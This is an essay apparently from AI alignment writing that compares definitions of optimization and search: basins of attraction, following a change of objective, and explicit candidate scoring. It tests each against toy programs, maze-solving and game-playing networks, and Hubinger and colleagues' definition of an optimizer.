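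The lid and the liver pass the test without optimizing the objective in question. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, describes an optimizer that fails the test. Filan borrowed the idea from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. In a case like Frankfurt's, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

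In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking ahead and choosing the moves most likely to win. He does not know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he starts to play badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would therefore improve his side's chances, so the definition implies that he is not optimizing for a win, although he plainly is.

A commenter on the post objected that if Filan only wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play, so carrying on was a failure to optimize. Filan may instead have wanted to win by himself, in which case Shin's presence doesn't count against him. But the commenter saw that this reasoning overlooks honest mistakes. A woman might press a button every day because everyone has convinced her that it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. If we judge her by results, we will conclude that she wants to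 destroy paintings. To get her goal right, we need to know what she believes, and we can't determine that from what happens in the room. The same is true of Filan, who doesn't know that Shin is there.

### A wide basin and a small target

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an *optimizing system* as a whole physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, despite disturbances on the way. The definition doesn't single out one part of the world as the optimizer. Flint calls the small set the *target configuration set* and the larger one the *basin of attraction*. A closed building site with workers, food, materials and a blueprint is an example. If someone pulls down a wall overnight, the workers rebuild it the next day. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one, so it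 is not an optimizing system with respect to the old orbit.

Systems can meet the definition to different degrees. A system is more robust if it recovers from larger disturbances, or from more kinds of them. A fence would stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot whose task is to get the ball there can lift it over the fence, so the system with the robot is more robust than the ball and valley alone. It is also more fragile in one respect, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot.

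Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Most programs crash or give wrong answers if someone overwrites a variable mid-run, but this one can continue from the new number and still reach 1.414. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, but for the code he gives, which uses a step size of 0.001, it is smaller. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program ends at −1.414. If the new value is 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops there. If it is 30, the next estimate is about −78, and the numbers then grow without limit. These failures don't count against the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge, but they show that one has to work out where the edge is.

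The bottle with its lid on fails the test as Flint describes it. The basin and the target are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A reader imagined a lid that let molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, and the bottle, lid and room would together be an optimizing system. That seems acceptable, because this lid does gather water.

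Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. The person and the economy around them form an optimizing system for earning money, and he thinks asking which organ does the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan thinks the definition gets the Go case right, at least against a weaker opponent. But if Shin is part of the system, the game tends towards a win even if something that cannot play Go takes Filan's place. To learn anything about Filan, we have to leave Shin out, and the definition gives no rule for where to draw the system's boundary.

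### Disturbing the four programs

The halving programs show how much recovering from a disturbance differs from searching. Suppose someone overwrites a number in each program with 10 while the program is working on b = 6.

The descent recovers. For b = 6, each step halves x and adds 1.5, so x goes from 10 to 6.5, 4.75, 3.875 and on towards 3. After four steps x rounds to 3, so the descent returns the right answer as long as at least four of its twenty steps remain.

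The scoring loop keeps a record of the best candidate so far and its score. Suppose the loop has just tested 3, and someone replaces the record with 10 and its true score of 40. The loop then tests 4, which scores −8, and records it because −8 is lower than 40. No later candidate scores below −8, and the loop never goes back to 3, so it returns 4. If the replacement happens before the loop reaches 3, the loop still returns 3. If it happens after the loop has tested 10, the loop returns 10. Whether the program recovers therefore depends on when the record is replaced, even though the program is searching the whole time.

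Neither the division nor the table has anything that would correct a wrong number, but a correction is easy to add. If the table program looked up the answer again every millisecond and copied it to the output, an output overwritten with 10 would go back to 3 almost at once.

| Program | What becomes 10 | Result for b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Table | the stored answer for 6 | 10 |
| Division | the quotient | 10 |
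| Scoring loop | the best candidate so far, just after testing 3 | 4 |
| Descent | the current x, with four or more steps left | 3 |
| Table that keeps copying its answer | the output | 3 |

By Flint's definition, the last program is an optimizing system for the answer 3. It reaches 3 from any of the 11 possible outputs and returns to it after every disturbance of the output. But it is still a table that never compares answers. The scoring loop would also become more robust if it went through the candidates repeatedly while keeping its record, because the second pass would replace 4 with 3. So the test seems to detect whether a program repeats a step that corrects errors, which a program can do with or without a search.

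A defender of the definition could consider a larger disturbance, in which someone changes the stored 3 as well as the output. The copying table then never recovers, but the descent never recovers either if someone changes its formula. Both programs recover from some disturbances and not from others, and an engineer could protect the stored answer by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. A part that is protected in this way could still be doing the optimizing, since a good AI system ought to survive the failure of one of its servers.

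### Balls, knives and hidden heat

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, if a weak one. Readers suggested many more cases, including a knife that gets duller with use, whatever state it starts in, and a leaf that turns yellow as it dries. Flint had counted billiards as a clear negative case because moving one ball changes where the others stop. When a reader pointed out that the balls always come to rest somewhere, Flint agreed that the table and balls are an optimizing system with respect to being at rest.

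His answer to cases of decay is that the target is not small. Physical systems tend towards the conditions that the most arrangements produce. Atoms can form dirt in far more ways than they can form a leaf, so a rotting leaf moves into a set containing almost every possible arrangement. The same answer probably works for the knife, since an edge can be blunt in many more ways than sharp.

But this answer could also rule out cases that Flint wants to keep. As another reader observed, entropy doesn't fall in a closed system, so the system never moves into a smaller set of arrangements if we count all its atoms. A mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil gives off heat and gas, and the atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways with a grown mushroom than with spores and fresh soil. The same is true of the ball, because friction turns its motion into heat, and the atoms of the slightly warmer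 valley have more possible arrangements than before. The ball ends up in a small target only if we describe its position and speed and ignore the heat.

So someone has to choose the variables, and a bad choice can make almost anything look powerful. A program that repeatedly sets a 64-bit variable to 0 takes about 18 billion billion starting values to a single result, which is 64 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. Doubling the variable's length doubles the score, although the task is no harder. The division program could score the same 64 bits by clearing some unused memory before returning its answer.

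### Solving in one step

The definition can also exclude real optimization. One reader described a program that receives the formula of a bowl-shaped loss, derives a formula for its slope, and solves for the point where the slope is zero. Given x² − bx, it derives 2x − b, sets this equal to zero, and returns b/2. Given 3x² − 12x, it derives 6x − 12 and returns 2. The loss determines what this program does, but the program produces no series of estimates that could recover from a disturbance, and if someone overwrites its one result, the result stays wrong.

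The same reader argued that the definition has a more basic fault, because it requires time. A system has to start outside the target and later be inside it, but an optimization problem is just a loss and a set of options, with no before or after. That seems a fair complaint if the question is what it means to minimize something, but it has less force against Flint, who was defining a kind of process. The one-step solver is also a process, though. It resembles the strike in the 1943 essay, where the snake aims at the frog but makes no correction once the strike has started.

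### Steering without learning

The first of Vanessa Kosoy's two main criticisms of Flint's definition is that it is not new. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule) already call a set that draws in nearby states an *attractor*. Flint acknowledged the connection. Kosoy added that his clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that starts anywhere in the basin ends up at the target, and a disturbance that leaves it in the basin only changes its starting point.

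The redundancy matters for the comparison with the four programs because, if disturbances add nothing, Flint's test requires only that many starting states lead to few final ones. A great many computations meet that requirement. For example, a program that tells odd numbers from even ones maps any number to one of two results.

Kosoy's second criticism is that Flint's definition omits learning. In her view, an agent can steer any world in some class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria tend to spread infection, and a warming climate can cause further warming, so on Flint's definition a pandemic and a runaway climate pose the same kind of risk as a dangerous AI, although they need very different remedies. This is a good reason not to use the definition for agents. It's less clear that optimization in general needs learning, since the scoring loop searches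 without learning anything about the world. Reaching an outcome in many worlds also doesn't show that a system learns, since a ball rolls downhill in any valley without learning anything.

### A loss for every flow

Flint could have used a preference ordering instead of a target set. One reader recommended this because a driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no final destination, only a direction of improvement. Flint replied that every system would then qualify, since we can always find an ordering that the system climbs. The reader doubted this, giving the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock, nothing else happens, so it is hard to see what ordering it could be climbing, apart from one that ranks everything equally.

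A theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978 settles much of this disagreement. It concerns *flows*, which are continuous rules for how every state of a system moves over time, on spaces that are *compact*, which roughly means bounded and including their own edges. A state is *chain recurrent* if we can leave it and return after as long a time as we like by following the flow and making occasional jumps, however small we require those jumps to be. Conley proved that every flow on a compact space has a continuous function that falls along every path outside the chain recurrent states and stays constant within each connected group of them.

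A bead on an upright wire hoop in thick syrup slides to the bottom from anywhere except the exact top, where it stays. The top and the bottom are the only chain recurrent positions, and the bead's height falls everywhere else. The hour hand of a clock, by contrast, returns to every position twice a day, so all its positions are chain recurrent and only a constant function meets the conditions of the theorem. Rosenblueth and colleagues were right that a clock doesn't head for any final condition.

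Like the clock hand, the rock has a constant function, because it stays wherever someone puts it and small jumps can take it from any place in the box to any other. The reader was right about the rock, and Flint was right about every continuous system on a compact space that has some states outside the recurrent part. Whether a gas in a sealed container has a falling function depends on how we describe it. If we describe every atom, the gas eventually comes back arbitrarily close to almost every state it has been in, as Henri Poincaré proved in the nineteenth century, so its function is constant. A falling function appears only when we leave out some of the detail, as with the ball and its heat.

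Conley's theorem thus resembles the construction of a trivial loss, but with exceptions. The standard proof also builds the function from the system's own behaviour. For each attractor, it takes a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on the states that never approach it, and decreasing over time in between. It then adds these functions with smaller and smaller weights. A natural loss, such as the height of the bead, may also work, but the theorem doesn't supply one.

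Flint's definition is stricter because it also requires a wide basin and a small target. The bead meets both requirements, since it slides back to a single position wherever on the hoop we push it, except exactly to the top. By this test, the bead is as clear a case of optimization as the descent, and a clearer one than the scoring loop.

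## Whether the output follows a change of objective

Pushing the bead along its hoop changes its position but not the point it moves toward. A different test is to change the objective, leave the rest of the system alone, and see whether the output becomes the minimizer of the new objective. A travel agent looking for the cheapest flight will find a different ticket if the customer asks for the fastest one instead, while a departures board shows the same flights whichever the customer wants.

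### Editing the four programs

Suppose b = 6 and someone adds 2x to the loss, which turns x² − 6x into x² − 4x. The scoring loop now computes 0, −3, −4, −3 and 0 for x = 0 to 4. The scores keep rising after that, so the loop returns 2. In the descent, the same change adds 2 to the slope. Each step then halves x and adds 1, so x goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Both programs return the new minimizer after an edit of a few characters.

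The table and the division contain no loss to which 2x could be added. If an observer writes down the division's trivial loss and adds 2x to it, the division still returns 3. The wrapper from Dewey's construction, which puts a scoring loop around the division, does contain that loss. Adding 2x there gives the candidate 3 a score of 0 + 6 = 6 and the candidate 0 a score of 1 + 0 = 1, the lowest of any candidate, so the wrapper returns 0. By this test, the wrapper is an optimizer and the division inside it is not.

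Someone can add 2x to a loss without knowing the new minimizer, but they have to work out that it is b/2 − 1 before they can edit the division to match. This difference is the answer to a defender of the objection who might reply that the division is just as easy to edit, since changing b/2 to b/2 − 1 makes it return the new minimizer, which is 2 for b = 6.

The difference is clearer with a less convenient change. Suppose we add 7 times the remainder when x² is divided by 5 to the loss. We can put this term into the scoring loop without knowing what the loop will then return. For b = 6, the scores for x = 0 to 5 become 0, 2, 20, 19, −1 and −5, and all the later ones are positive, so the loop returns 5. To make the division return the right answers for this loss, we would first have to find the answer for each b by scoring the candidates ourselves.

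### Retargeting a search

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines optimizing systems by their basins and targets, also describes a property called *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target but leave it an optimizing system. If a robot's task is to move a vase to a certain spot, changing a few of its memory registers can make it move the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint treats retargetability as one way optimizing systems differ and doesn't require them to have it.

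The ball shows how much Flint's condition depends on the word "microscopic". The height of the ground acts as the ball's loss, and someone with an excavator could change it. If they dug a deep hollow, a ball released on its slopes would roll to the bottom, and they wouldn't need to work out its route. The ball therefore follows a change of objective much as the descent does, and it fails Flint's condition only because the change involves moving so much earth. The size of the edit is a useful measure of how separate the objective is from the rest of the system, but it doesn't determine whether the output follows a change of objective.

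Wentworth (2022) based a safety proposal on retargeting in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a future AI system will have an internal concept of whatever we want it to aim at, such as its user's intentions, and an internal search process that can work towards many different targets. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to find both and connect the search directly to the concept. If this worked, nobody would have to worry that a learned optimizer had acquired the wrong objective in training, although someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous.

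Readers objected that a good search contains parts that suit only one goal. One critic gave the example of A*, a route-finding method that extends the most promising path first. It judges each path by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go, so anyone who changes the goal must also change the estimate. Another reader imagined giving Stockfish, a chess program, the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its rules for judging which moves are likely to win would not help, and someone would probably have to recompute its whole table of stored endgames.

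Wentworth replied that a program can produce such estimates for itself by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a usable estimate for any start and finish. He also thought people are retargetable, and listed things a colleague had done at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The critic came to accept that a trained system could be built like this, but still expected real ones to be tuned more closely to the tasks they were trained on.

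The descent has the same weakness as Stockfish on a small scale. If we multiply its loss by 5, the minimizer for b = 6 is still 3, but the slope is five times as steep, so a step size of 0.25 now overshoots, as 1.1 did on the original loss. After twenty steps the program returns −9,973. Reducing the step size to 0.05 fixes the problem completely. So a program can search and still fail the test if we change only the loss, because some of its other parts were chosen to suit the old loss. We could let the editor adjust those parts too, but then it is harder to tell how much of the new problem the editor has solved.

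### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects, and they turned this kind of test into a formal procedure.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing p or q can reverse the best choice:

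| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Going right is best when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is p, the one for getting the cheese is q, and the one for the mouse's choice is its rule for choosing. An *intervention* sets a variable by hand and can target either kind. If we pick up the mouse once and put it on the left, we set its position without changing p, and the mouse could not have prepared for this. If we change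 p and run many trials, the mouse can learn about the change and adopt a new rule.

The procedure for finding agents has three parts:

1. Change one mechanism, such as q, and keep all the others fixed except the mouse's rule. If the rule changes, it responds to q.
2. Repeat this with the mouse's choice disconnected from its position, so that the choice has no effect on anything. An agent's rule now stops responding. If the rule still changes, the reason can't be what the choice would achieve.
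3. Separate ends from means. If we disconnect the mouse's position from getting the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to p, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model, and the mouse adapts to changes in it all the same, so the cheese is the end.

They prove that this procedure identifies the decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that the agent makes the best choice after every change and always breaks ties in the same way. Real mice are not that reliable, so the results with real animals would be statistical.

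The mouse wants cheese throughout, but changing p still changes the objective if the loss of each option is the chance of missing the cheese. That loss depends on both p and q, so an intervention on either one gives the two options new losses. An agent is a system whose choice follows these losses.

### Thermostats and frozen networks

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But if the designers had known about the new machine, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

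They say the same about most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Retraining in a changed environment would produce different behaviour, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished network generally doesn't, because its weights are fixed and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

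That may be right for their purpose of finding out where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it doesn't help us distinguish a search from a table. A programmer who wanted the minimizer of x² − bx + 2x would have stored different answers in the table, so the table together with its programmer passes the test, as do the other three programs together with their programmers. To learn whether a program itself follows its objective, we have to test it without its programmer.

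We also have to make sure the change reaches the system. The scoring loop's code is as fixed as the weights of a trained network, but a version that received the loss as an input would follow any loss it was given. A trained network with fixed weights might do the same if its inputs contained information about the new situation. We therefore can't tell whether a network would follow a change of objective just from the fact that its weights are fixed, and have to test it.

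### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a maze-solving network with 3.5 million weights. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Using three distances measured in the maze, the researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

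They examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, about halfway through the network. This layer has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16. In 11 of these channels, the high values appear at the location of the cheese.

To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in other mazes and looked at the network's most probable move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

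They then set a single activation to a high value by hand, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, calculated the probability of each move along the direct route to the chosen square, and took the geometric mean. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, compared with 0.2 for a network choosing at random among its five actions. These are probabilities per move, so the chance of following a ten-move route without deviating is only about 1.3 per cent at 0.647 and 2.6 per cent at 0.695.

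Steering was harder toward squares far from the route to the top right corner, and in larger mazes. Actually putting the cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. If these edits adjusted the strength of a goal, one would expect both adding and subtracting to change the network's behavior.

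Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are retargetable, and their results show that it at least partly follows a changed target position. But the edits may have changed where the network detects cheese rather than its objective. They found that subtracting the cheese difference often amounts to hiding the cheese from the network. A set of reflexes for heading towards cheese would also follow an edit to the cheese's apparent position. The experiment is good evidence that a particular part of the network represents the target, but weaker evidence that the network searches for a route.

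### Later attempts

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban and found signs of the same two-way search that Taufeeque and colleagues reported. They trained simple probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In some cases the network first plans a short route, then drops it because it is blocked and plans a longer one.

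By editing these activations, Bush and colleagues could make the network form and carry out a plan they had chosen, which shows that the plan affects what the network does. But they did not change the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The equivalent in the descent would be to overwrite x while leaving the loss unchanged.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports an attempt to change the goal itself. According to the paper, Sokoban makes retargeting that network infeasible, so the experiment uses a network with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Craftax rewards a player for many different achievements, such as gathering wood, making tools and fighting monsters, so a network might learn to use one general planning ability for each of them in turn.

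Probes on the network's activations could predict which achievement or item would come next, but probes given only the game screen's data predicted it about as well. There was therefore no sign that the network represented a current goal. Pushing the activations in the directions found with the activation probes didn't make the network pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained the network further with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original network to do as well on the new reward as the retrained one. The weights for hunting zombies and for hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, and a network that received the weights for two goals usually pursued both.

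The edit changed only 500 of 5 million weights, but nobody could have written it down from the new reward alone, because finding it took 50 million further steps of training. Similarly, changing b/2 to b/2 − 1 is a short edit only because someone has already solved the new problem. The write-up interprets the results as showing reflexes tied to particular goals, with no long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. It also says it is unclear how the method would work for a goal the network had not encountered in training.

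### A table with a list of goals

The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose someone extends the halving table with a setting k, which can be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and stores the minimizer of x² − bx + kx for each k and each b. The new table has 6 × 11 = 66 entries. For b = 6, it returns 3 when k is 0. If we change k to 2, it returns 2, as the scoring loop does when we add 2x to its loss. The output follows the objective for every stored value of k, the change is tiny, and whoever changes k doesn't need to know the answer. But the table still only looks up stored answers, and all the minimizing took place before anyone used it.

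One reply is to test a goal that isn't on the list. The table has no entry for k = 3, but the scoring loop can handle it. No one could extend the table to cover every loss the loop can follow. If a loss can give each of the 11 candidates any whole-number score from 0 to 99, there are 100¹¹, or 10²², possible losses, and the table would need an entry for each. So a compact system that follows a very wide range of objectives can't be a simple lookup table.

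A program whose output follows a change of objective could still be computing a formula. For any number c, the minimizer of x² − cx is c/2, and the division program returns c/2 when given c. If we regard c as part of the objective, the program's output follows infinitely many objectives, although the program never compares candidates.

This also weakens the reply to the person who rewrote the division. Anyone can see, without looking for a minimum, that adding 2x to x² − 6x gives x² − 4x, and entering 4 instead of 6 makes the division return 2. The reply holds for the loss that includes the remainder, but not for changes that only turn one loss of the form x² − cx into another.

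### Changing the evidence

A program that applies Bayes' rule raises the same problem. In the earlier example, with an even prior and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the posterior of 0.8 and 0.2 minimizes the free energy F. The likelihoods are part of F, so changing the first likelihood to 0.6 changes F. The program then multiplies the prior by the likelihoods to get 0.3 and 0.1, divides each by their sum, and returns 0.75 and 0.25, which is the minimizer of the new F. It will find the minimizer for any prior and likelihoods. If changing these counts as changing the objective, a program that only multiplies and divides passes the test perfectly.

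Other changes to F have a different result, such as deleting the divergence from the prior and keeping only the misfit to the evidence. The minimizer is then certainty in the first hypothesis, because nothing penalizes moving away from the prior. A program that lowers F step by step would now move toward certainty. The Bayesian calculator has no divergence term to delete, so it still returns 0.8 and 0.2. We could make it return 1 and 0 by entering a likelihood of zero for the second hypothesis, but we would first have to work out which hypothesis should get probability 1.

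So whether the calculator follows its objective depends on which objectives we mean. It follows every F that results from changing the prior or the likelihoods, but not other kinds of loss.

### Stating the family

The criterion therefore has to include a *family* of objectives, which is the set of losses that we are allowed to switch between. The family must contain at least two losses with different minimizers. A system follows the family if, for every loss in it, there is an edit or an input that meets three conditions:

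1. We can write it down from the loss without first finding the minimizer.
2. It leaves the rest of the system as it was.
3. It makes the system return the minimizer of that loss, among the outputs the system can produce.

A single trivial loss isn't a family, because there is no other loss to switch to. A collection of trivial losses, one for each possible output, doesn't help either. We can't specify a loss that is 0 for the output 7 and 1 for all the others without naming its minimizer, so the edit fails the first condition.

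The four programs give these results when b starts at 6 and we make one change at a time:

| Change | New minimizer | Table | Division | Scoring loop | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b becomes 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 2x to the loss | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 7 times the remainder of x² ÷ 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | no usable slope |
| Multiply the loss by 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −9,973 |

All four programs follow every change of objective if the family contains only losses of the form x² − bx. Only the scoring loop does if the family contains every loss on the 11 candidates. The descent is in between, since it follows smooth, bowl-shaped losses that are not too steep. In the last row, the table and the division are right only because the minimizer hasn't moved, so a correct output after one change is weak evidence that a program follows the objective.

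Kenton and colleagues accept a similar relativity. In their procedure, whether something is a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave the cheese out of the model but keep the mouse's position, the procedure will identify the position as the mouse's goal. They say this choice of variables amounts to a frame for describing the system.

Two people who agree on a family of targets and on what counts as leaving the rest alone can run the same test and should get the same answer, so the result isn't arbitrary. Which family to choose depends on what they want to know. Wentworth's proposal needs a search that follows targets as varied as the things people might intend. The maze network follows, to some extent, a family of positions in a maze, and its success with those is weak evidence about the wider family.

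A process whose output follows a wide family of losses isn't necessarily a search either. The one-step solver that a reader described to Flint follows any bowl-shaped loss whose equation it can solve, including many that are too steep for the descent. Its output depends closely on the objective, but its computation never involves more than one candidate.

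## Whether candidates are generated, scored and compared

The one-step solver suggests looking for the candidates themselves. By this criterion, a system searches only if it contains candidates and scores, and the scores decide its output. Someone who picks a restaurant from a page of reviews is searching, because they have several options with ratings and may pick another if a rating changes. But a person who always goes to the only restaurant they know has no options to compare, even if it happens to be the best in town.

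### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap doesn't qualify, although the person who designed it does, because they searched through possible tools for one that would keep the water in. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything. TreeQN, a game-playing agent, is an optimizer by design because its network contains a small tree search over predicted future states, which it uses to estimate the value of each action. Hubinger and colleagues think training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that nobody designed to search.

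Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect a system that searches to pursue a coherent objective. In a footnote they call this a reasonable assumption, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. It may not be sufficient, because a scoring loop that draws new random scores every time it runs is searching, but its outputs serve no common objective. It may not be necessary either, since a homing torpedo heads consistently for its target without comparing courses. So even if the definition identifies searches perfectly, it may miss some of the systems they worry about.

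### Changing a score

An experimenter who can edit a system while it runs can test for a search by intervening. The system has to meet three conditions:

1. Some of its internal states stand for different candidates.
2. Other internal states stand for the scores of those candidates.
3. If the experimenter changes one score and leaves everything else alone, the system chooses what it would choose if the candidate really had that score.

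In the scoring loop with b = 6, the candidate 5 has a score of −5 and the winner, 3, has a score of −9. If the experimenter overwrites the −5 with a number above −9, such as −8.5, the loop still returns 3. If the new number is below −9, such as −20, the loop returns 5. This threshold is better evidence that the number is a score than a single changed output would be. A switch that turned on the answer 5 could have its threshold anywhere, but a score has to change the output exactly where it falls below the score of 3.

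The table and the division have no states like these. An observer who writes down their trivial losses assigns the scores after the program has produced its output, so the scores can't have caused that output.

The wrapper is harder to exclude because it computes its trivial loss itself, by comparing each candidate with the quotient. If the experimenter changes candidate 5's score from 1 to −1, the wrapper returns 5, so it meets all three conditions. But its scores only pass on an answer that the program has already computed. If the experimenter overwrites the quotient with 8 before the scoring begins, candidate 8 gets the score 0 and the wrapper returns 8.

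The test therefore needs a fourth condition, that the system doesn't compute its choice before it computes the scores. The scoring loop meets this condition because it doesn't represent the answer until it has started scoring candidates.

### Slopes, partial routes and equations

The descent program holds one value of x at a time and computes the slope, 2x − b, but never x² − bx. It therefore has no scores and fails the second condition if that condition is taken literally. This would be a strange result, since Hubinger and colleagues say that the learning algorithms that train networks are optimizers, and most of these algorithms use gradient descent.

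But the slope gives the same information as a comparison of nearby candidates. At x = 0 with b = 6, the slope is −6, so a slightly larger x has a lower loss and a slightly smaller x has a higher one. A less efficient program could get this result by scoring two candidates. The loss is −0.0599 at x = 0.01 and 0.0601 at x = −0.01, and dividing the difference by 0.02 gives −6 again.

If the slope counts as a comparison between neighbouring candidates, the intervention has to be repeated at every step. Changing only the first slope from −6 to 6 sends x to −1.5 instead of 1.5, but the later steps still bring it to 3. Adding 2 to the slope at every step makes the program return 2. The output therefore depends on all the comparisons together rather than on any single one. It seems right to call this a search that generates its candidates one at a time.

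An algorithm for finding the shortest route, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, raises a different problem, because it leaves most whole routes without a score. Suppose the roads between four towns have these lengths:

| Road | Length in km |
|---|---|
| A to B | 2 |
| A to C | 5 |
| B to C | 1 |
| B to D | 7 |
| C to D | 3 |

To get from A to D, the algorithm records the shortest distance it has found so far to each town. It reaches B at 2 km, then C at 3 km by way of B, which is shorter than the direct road from A. It reaches D at 6 km by way of C, which is shorter than the 9 km route A–B–D, and returns the route A–B–C–D. It never computes the length of A–C–D, which is 8 km, or of A–C–B–D, which is 13 km, because it dropped the direct road to C once it had found a shorter way there. On a trip of 20 stages with two alternative roads for each, 20 comparisons are enough to choose among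 1,048,576 routes.

The algorithm scores parts of routes but very few whole routes, so an experimenter who looked only for scores of whole routes might conclude that it doesn't search. If the experimenter changes the distance to C by way of B from 3 to 6, the algorithm keeps the direct road to C and returns A–C–D, so it passes the test when partial routes are counted as the candidates. A failed test may therefore mean only that the experimenter was looking for the wrong candidates, which is a serious risk with a network that nobody fully understands.

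The one-step solver fails the test however we choose the candidates. It is a minimization process because it uses the loss, but it isn't a search because it derives a single answer without generating or comparing alternatives. A more general solver might try several rules of algebra on an equation and keep the result that looks closest to a solution. That would be a search, but its candidates would be steps in a derivation, scored by how simple they made the equation. The solver would manipulate the original loss algebraically without using it to score the candidates.

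### Selection and control

In 2019 Abram Demski distinguished two kinds of process that people call optimization, *selection* and *control*. A selection process can try out options and see how good they are before it commits to one, as a chess program does with moves it never plays. A control process acts as it goes and can't undo what it has done. A torpedo, for example, follows one course and has no way to tell how a different course would have gone.

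The causal test detects selection. The torpedo's error signal, like the slope in the descent program, shows which way to correct. But the positions the torpedo passes through are not candidates, because it can't reject them afterward.

The same arithmetic can be used for search or for control. A computer that runs the descent on x² − 6x tries 1.5 and then 2.25, but these values affect nothing outside the program, which returns only the final value. If a motor used the same formula to set a valve, water would flow through the valve at 1.5 and at 2.25, and the process would be control. Whether a procedure counts as a search can therefore depend on whether its intermediate steps have effects of their own.

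A controller can also contain a selection process. For example, a missile with a map could compare simulated routes before each turn, and the 2019 definition would then apply to the part that compares them. A missile that only follows its error signal doesn't meet the definition but is still dangerous to the ship it is chasing, so at least in this case, a system can pursue a target without searching.

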